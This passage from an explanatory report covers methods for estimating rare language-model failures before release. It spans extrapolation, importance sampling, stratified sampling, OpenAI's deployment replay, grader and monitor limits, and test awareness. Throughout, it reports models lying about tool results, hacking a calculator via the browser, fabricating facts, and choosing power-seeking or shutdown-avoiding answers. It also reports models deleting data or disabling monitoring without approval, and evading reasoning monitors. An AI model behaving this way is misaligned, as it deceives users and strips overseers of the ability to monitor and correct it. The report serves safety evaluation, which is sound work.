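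Another option is linkage, which means matching one person's records across sources. *Linking clinical trial data with real-world data for enhanced clinical evidence generation* describes several trials in which researchers followed participants through routine health records. In one vaccine trial, they used national identity numbers to extend the follow-up. Linkage can reveal harms that take years to appear, without the confounding that comes from patients choosing their own treatment. But it adds no participants, so a harm that affects one person in 100,000 would probably still go unseen.

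## Estimating rare AI misbehaviour before release

To study rare failures, AI developers can give a model the same prompt 10,000 times, starting afresh each time. Drug companies can't test a drug on the same patient this way. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on the next. Developers can also read these probabilities to see how close a model came to failing, even if it never failed.

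Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single run can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

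Even 10,000 responses per prompt are too few for the rarest failures, and generating them is expensive. Researchers therefore either extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failure, or make failures artificially common and then correct their estimates for the increase.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the probability that a prompt produces a given bad output. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a large deployment will include worse prompts than any in the test set. Their method forecasts how bad the worst prompt will be:

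1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities close to zero.
2. Rank the scores. With 1,000 test prompts, about 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, 2 in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. Call the share of prompts above a given score S(ψ).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
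4. Among n prompts in deployment, expect the worst to be about a 1-in-n prompt. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a, which converts back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which

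S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

At high scores, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is close to zero. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small, S(ψ) is close to that term, and log S(ψ) is approximately −ψ/β + μ/β, a straight line in ψ with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation probabilities are of the Gumbel type, so the assumption has to be tested on data.

Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 prompts has one of 1 in 1,000. The value of −ln p then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of 25%. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln p by another 25%:

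| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad output when each prompt runs once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a bad output. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

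### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models for two kinds of behaviour, misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude would respond with one particular harmful sentence, or a key word from it. For misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a job such as medical assistant. They measured the probability that the model would choose the undesired answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

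For the worst prompt, they used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast for up to 90,000. For the chance of at least one bad output, they forecast for up to 500,000 prompts, drawn with repeats from the generated ones. The baseline method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

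| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the misuse forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average to produce that average error. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

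A smaller experiment was closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word, instead of calculating the probability of one sentence. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test set. These forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts, but a popular chatbot receives billions. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

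Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because Jones and colleagues generated their prompts from a few fixed instructions, while real users write more varied ones.

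Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. The ten highest scores in a small test set depend partly on luck, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The true curve may also bend away from the line in either direction. Finally, deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set, which makes the forecast too low. They demonstrated this with a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract the password, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

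They propose training the model itself until its scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. They also warn that a model trained this way could lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its response.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling takes responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which failures are common. Each harmful response then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

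weight of a response = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

estimated rate = sum of the weights of the harmful responses / number of responses sampled

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response to a prompt 1 time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it 1 time in 5. The weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. Collecting 100 harmful responses from the original model would take about a million responses. In practice, the reduction in the number of responses needed is much smaller, because harmful responses vary in wording and their weights vary too.

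Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They found the direction in those signals that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and partly removed it, so the model refused less often. Removing too much makes the estimate erratic, because the unsafe version then writes responses that the original almost never would. They therefore blended the unsafe version's probabilities with the original's, let the original finish some responses, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

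With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times and say that 500 responses are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker at such low rates because a failure with that probability occurs on average only once in 10,000 direct samples, and 37% of the time not at all. The comparison excluded requests with no observed failures.

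The method also depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. In the example above, a harmless response has a weight of about 1.25 (0.9999 / 0.8). If the grader wrongly flags one of the 500, the estimate rises by 1.25 / 500, or 0.0025, which is 25 times the true rate.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will respond to similar ones.

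They then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst result among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts. It does not show that the method can predict responses to new kinds of request.

### Sampling rare prompts

Researchers can also use importance sampling to find rare prompts. Wu and Hilton did this with very small models of one to four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often each kind would make the model produce a particular next token. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4 billion times per kind of input, and these were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each estimation method about 65,000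 runs.

Two versions of importance sampling searched for inputs that favoured the token and then reweighted them. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal signals or outputs and calculated how often the model would output the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it fails and gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that triggers the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest outputs.

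For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't require finding a bad input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but one can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

Stratified sampling is simpler. Developers divide the prompts into groups, test some from each group, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of all prompts:

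estimated rate = Σ (group's share of all prompts × failure rate in the group's sample)

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of prompts as risky. The developer tests 1,000 prompts from each group and finds 50 failures among the marked prompts and none among the unmarked ones. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. But by the rule of three, the failure rate among the unmarked prompts could still be 0.3%, which would make the overall rate about seven times as high. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unmarked prompts, so the developer should test more of them.

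*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that estimates made by sampling from groups of prompts are correct on average however the prompts are grouped, as long as every group is sampled at random. Poorly chosen groups only make the estimate less precise. Online platforms use a similar method to estimate how common rule-breaking posts are. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a risk score affects which posts are sampled, but a separate model labels whether they break the rules.

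### Failures that the sample does not contain

A reader's comment on *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post about extrapolating from a less safe version of a model, describes a simple way for such methods to go wrong. A model may have two insults, "numbskull" and "buffoon", and its unsafe version may use only one of them more often. With invented numbers:

| Insult | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight |
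|---|---|---|---|
| "numbskull" | 2 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| "buffoon" | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 |

The method's estimates average out to the true rate of insults, 1 in 10,000, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. If a developer samples 1,000 responses from the unsafe version, there is a 99% chance that none contains "buffoon", in which case the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000, five times too low. In most of the remaining cases, a single "buffoon" will make the estimate about 80 times too high.

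*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A partial remedy is to draw some of the sample from the original distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when sampling test questions. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents extreme overestimates, but in the example above the sample would still contain no "buffoon" about 98% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an unsafe version, and spends more of the budget on half-written responses that seem likely to end in failure.

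In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared reweighting with extrapolation on a model trained to write secure code. To extrapolate, they reversed the effect of the training until insecure code became common, measured its rate at that point, and extended the trend back to the trained model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

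In two cases, none of the failing programs from the direct counts appeared in the amplified sample. Reweighting that sample gave estimates of 0.013 and 11 times the direct count, while extrapolation gave 1.31 and 0.86 times. Where the sample contained nearly all the failing programs, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation. A developer can't tell in advance which situation applies, because that would require the large direct count these methods are meant to avoid. The experiments also covered only short pieces of code from one model.

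### From test prompts to real harm

All these estimates apply to the prompts the developer chose. A search for prompts that break the model can find serious failures, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how often they would occur. Estimating that frequency requires test prompts that resemble real use. Developers can get these by replaying users' past conversations, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

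Past prompts may still be a poor guide to future ones, because users adapt. Suppose a wording that defeats the safeguards accounts for one prompt in a million during testing. If someone posts it online and its share rises to one in 1,000, it will produce a thousand times as many harmful responses, although the model has not changed. Jones and colleagues did not test for such shifts. Angell and colleagues studied only single responses from models that do not reason before answering, so their results do not cover long conversations or agents.

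Even a perfect forecast of how often a model misbehaves would not show how often people are injured as a result. For example, the misuse experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained a key word, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

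## Replaying real conversations and checking the forecast after release

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot has millions of realistic test prompts in its logs. OpenAI uses its logs for deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next response in conversations that users had with an older model. A grader then measures how often the new model misbehaves, and this rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's responses to real users. OpenAI compares the observed rate with the forecast, which shows how far to trust the test.

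### The five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how to forecast the behaviour of a new model, X, from conversations with an older model, Y:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
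3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for every kind of misbehaviour of interest, old or new, and count the responses it labels.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to X's real conversations and compare the rates.

The notation X → Y stands for X's responses to prefixes from Y's conversations. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2. For a misbehaviour category c, the forecast is r_c(X → Y), the share of these responses that the grader labels as c. The outcome is r_c(X), the same share among X's responses in real use.

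The forecast and the rate measured after release both depend on the grader. If the grader misses half of all cases in both periods, the two figures can match exactly while both are half the true rate.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models write out their reasoning before they answer. A grader based on GPT-5 checked the conversations for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of the response, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search, and for these the grader could also read the model's reasoning.

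The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

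The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These cover only nine of the content categories, and the share of them that a model fails is far higher than its failure rate in ordinary use. To convert one into the other, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

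ln(rate in real use) = α × ln(share of challenging prompts failed) + β

This baseline is a line with two unknowns, and they had only three earlier models to fit it to. That is a weak basis, so the baseline is easier to beat than it may sound.

Some categories had no cases at all in a sample, which would make ratios between rates meaningless. The researchers therefore used Jeffreys smoothing, where K is the number of labelled responses among N:

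smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

With no cases in 200,000 responses, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000. With 100 cases, smoothing raises the rate only from 50 to 50.25 per 100,000. The formula comes from a prior distribution for a single rate, though it resembles the 0.5 correction in meta-analysis.

The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. The multiplicative error is the larger of forecast/outcome and outcome/forecast. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. For the formal tests they used the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a forecast p makes the observed count less surprising:

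score = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

Forecasting the true rate gives the best score on average. The score gives more weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, because being wrong by a given factor changes the score more when K is large.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The median multiplicative error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The results for GPT-5.4 varied a great deal by category. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

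| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, where the model misstates or invents what a tool returned. The real rate tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low.

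Replay was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the nine categories that the challenging prompts cover, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. When smaller changes in the nine categories are included, the gap narrows, with replay predicting 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts 16.

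The comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage. Three of the baseline's six errors concern extremism, where none of the models failed any challenging prompt, so the baseline predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay is right on 9 of 10 changes and the baseline on 7. Nine of the original 13 changes also come from the retrospective forecasts.

A stronger baseline was to forecast that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Its median error would also have been about 1.5, and its largest error about 5, compared with replay's 21. Replay was more accurate than this baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, and selecting those categories afterwards puts the baseline at a disadvantage,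 because its error in each of them is at least 1.5 by definition.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation is because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with outcomes of about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

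### The registered tests

The researchers formally tested whether replay had a better average score than each baseline. If neither method is better, the difference in each category is equally likely to favour one or the other. They therefore recalculated the average difference for every possible combination of signs and counted how often it favoured replay at least as much as the observed average did. With nine categories there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of them favoured replay at least that much.

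| Forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, after correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI's pre-release forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. The revised forecasts at first clearly beat the challenging prompts, but the researchers then found a programming error that had made this baseline look worse than it was. After the correction, the p-value was 0.047, which they do not treat as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes when they fixed the error. The correction made their own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect them of choosing a convenient analysis.

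They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Replay had scored slightly better than the previous model's rates, and correcting this error accounts for essentially all of the change to slightly worse. Without that category, replay would have had the better average score. The test therefore provides no evidence that replay predicts better than the previous model's rates, but it is too sensitive to one common category to show that replay predicts worse.

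### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 implies about 12 cases in 700,000 responses, but the real rate implies about 246. This was the largest error, and in the dangerous direction, because the rate was forecast to fall from GPT-5.2's level but instead tripled.

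The researchers traced errors like this by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = (r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)) × (r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4))

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old prompts instead of new ones, since the model and the replay environment are the same. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the source of the prompts are the same. The two effects can offset each other. If old prompts double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

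With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have reduced the measured rate of calculator hacking by at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5). The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated the replayed responses differently from the real product. They say they have since fixed this. Such a problem would be easier to fix than one caused by prompts, because a developer can improve its software before release but can't collect the prompts that users will write afterwards.

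Developers can estimate the environment's error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, where they already know the real rate. This is similar to using negative controls in drug studies. They could then correct the forecast:

corrected forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's replay rate / old model's replay rate)

For hate, GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8 per 100,000 before smoothing, and its replay rate was 14.3. GPT-5.4's replay rate was 25.1, so its corrected forecast is 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or about 31, compared with a real rate of 39. Across the nine categories with published figures, this correction reduces the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5 to about 1.25. It doesn't help with extremism, which has too few cases, and it assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally.

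OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, similarly forecasts changes by comparing replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and related behaviour. Several errors in the second category were too large to be due to chance.

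OpenAI did not check the forecasts it had published in April 2026 for GPT-5.5, the next model after GPT-5.4, because it had changed its replay software so much that the old forecasts and the new counts were no longer comparable. A check after release works only if the developer preserves the procedure it used to make the forecast.

The choice of prompts also matters, because for the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's researchers therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. They can't be sure that users caused the weekly variation, because OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during that time.

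### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

A grader for known categories of misbehaviour will miss kinds that nobody has described, so the method also searches for these automatically. The researchers found that searching replayed GPT-5.1 responses would have revealed calculator hacking before release. GPT-5.1 produced this behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, so the older conversations did not need to contain it.

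After the release of GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real responses and found nothing new. To work out how common an unseen behaviour could still be, they assumed that the search always finds a behaviour with at least 10 cases in the sample. They also allowed for up to 10 new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough. Each kind could therefore have at most a 5% / 10 = 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

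P(fewer than 10 cases among 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.005

Under a Poisson distribution, this condition holds when the expected number of cases is about 20. The threshold is therefore 20 / 700,000, or about 0.003% (1 response in 35,000). This is almost seven times the bound from the rule of three (3 / 700,000), because the researchers required ten cases instead of one and allowed for ten kinds of misbehaviour. By the same calculation, a replay of 200,000 responses would have a threshold of 0.01%. A behaviour with a rate just below 0.003% would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

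The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of a perfect search. The only direct evidence for it comes from calculator hacking, which was fairly common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harder test of a similar monitor, which rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed one category's description at a time from the monitor's instructions, then reran the monitor on cases from that category that it had rated 3. The monitor still rated 95% of these cases at least 2, but fewer than half at 3, the level at which staff usually review a case. A monitor may therefore detect a new kind of misbehaviour but rate it too low to prompt a review.

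### Whether the model knows it is in a test

Test results can mislead if a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Many tests are easy to recognise because they contain exam-style questions or require a file called "solution.py". Replay removes most of these clues, because real users wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

OpenAI's researchers measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also searched that reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

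| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. Some real conversations also look like tests, for instance when users try out the model's abilities or ask for help with school assignments.

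This experiment was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier responses aren't in its style. Newer models also seem to suspect tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models produced the original conversations, so the comparison with them isn't exact. OpenAI reports that the rate of metagaming was still almost the same in replay as in real use.

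Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One possible reason is that models take more risks when they think nothing real is at stake. A developer therefore can't assume that misbehaviour is more common in real use than in tests, or correct for awareness simply by raising the forecast.

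### Replaying coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run commands and contact other services. The files have often changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could delete real data. Unexpected tool results can also reveal to the model that it is in a replay. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter wrote that models mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last read it, although this also happens in real use.

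OpenAI's solution is to have another language model predict what each tool would have returned. This simulator can consult the original conversation, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It can also safely run commands on a copy of the code from the time of the task.

To test the simulator, the researchers used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. They showed a judge (a version of GPT-5.4) a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the simulated one half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, though a score near 50% shows only that this particular judge could not tell them apart. In later tests with newer models, the judge chose the simulated version about 42% of the time.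 The judge was also newer, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the simulator had become less realistic.

OpenAI has used this method to compare models before its staff use them widely. It forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. OpenAI then monitored real use by its staff and found increases of similar size. This is encouraging evidence for the method, although staff may use agents differently from customers.

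In a later replay of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

### Using public conversations instead

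Outsiders generally can't access developers' logs, so OpenAI also tested replay with WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

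*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is a wide range, but the rates spanned a factor of about 10,000, so WildChat can at least separate common failures from rare ones. It also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although no model behaved that way when volunteers wrote the prompts.

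Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. For misaligned behaviour, the average error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covers fewer models, it rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a grader can't detect the model's uncertainty from a confident answer alone.

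WildChat's main weakness is behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task, and found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, because these six are among the eight categories of misaligned behaviour. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, with the larger one raised by a few very large errors. The weakness is still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages, and volunteers in 2023 were not giving work to agents.

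Researchers can also use public prompts to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about serious misalignment, and the WildChat results ranked them in almost the same order as Petri did (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether this is because WildChat picks up a tendency towards serious misalignment or because ordinary mistakes also determine much of the Petri score. GPT-5.4 may also favour other OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

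### Where replay falls short

The ChatGPT forecasts apply only to part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers excluded people who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through other companies' software. If people turn to temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the sample will underrepresent the conversations where certain harms are most likely.

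Replay also tests only one new response at a time. When GPT-5.4 answers a prefix from GPT-5.2, the older model wrote all the earlier responses. A new model that gradually encourages a user to depend on it would have no chance to do so. The forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, which fits this explanation, but the replay environment could also be the cause. In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

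For some categories, the grader also depends on the model's reasoning being honest. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a new model hides its intentions, the grader will undercount deception both before and after release, so the forecast could look accurate while the real rate is rising.

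Finally, replay can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers could look for rarer failures by oversampling risky prompts or extrapolating from near-failures. Neither method would help if a failure depends on a new tool or ability that users have had no reason to mention yet.

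## Evidence of rare harms to chatbot users

Researchers look for harm to chatbot users in trials, developers' logs, health records, and reports from users, families and journalists. The most serious suspected harms are psychosis, mania and suicide. In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality and may have delusions (fixed false beliefs). Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy. All three also occur in people who don't use chatbots. News stories often use the term "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

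### A trial and platform data side by side

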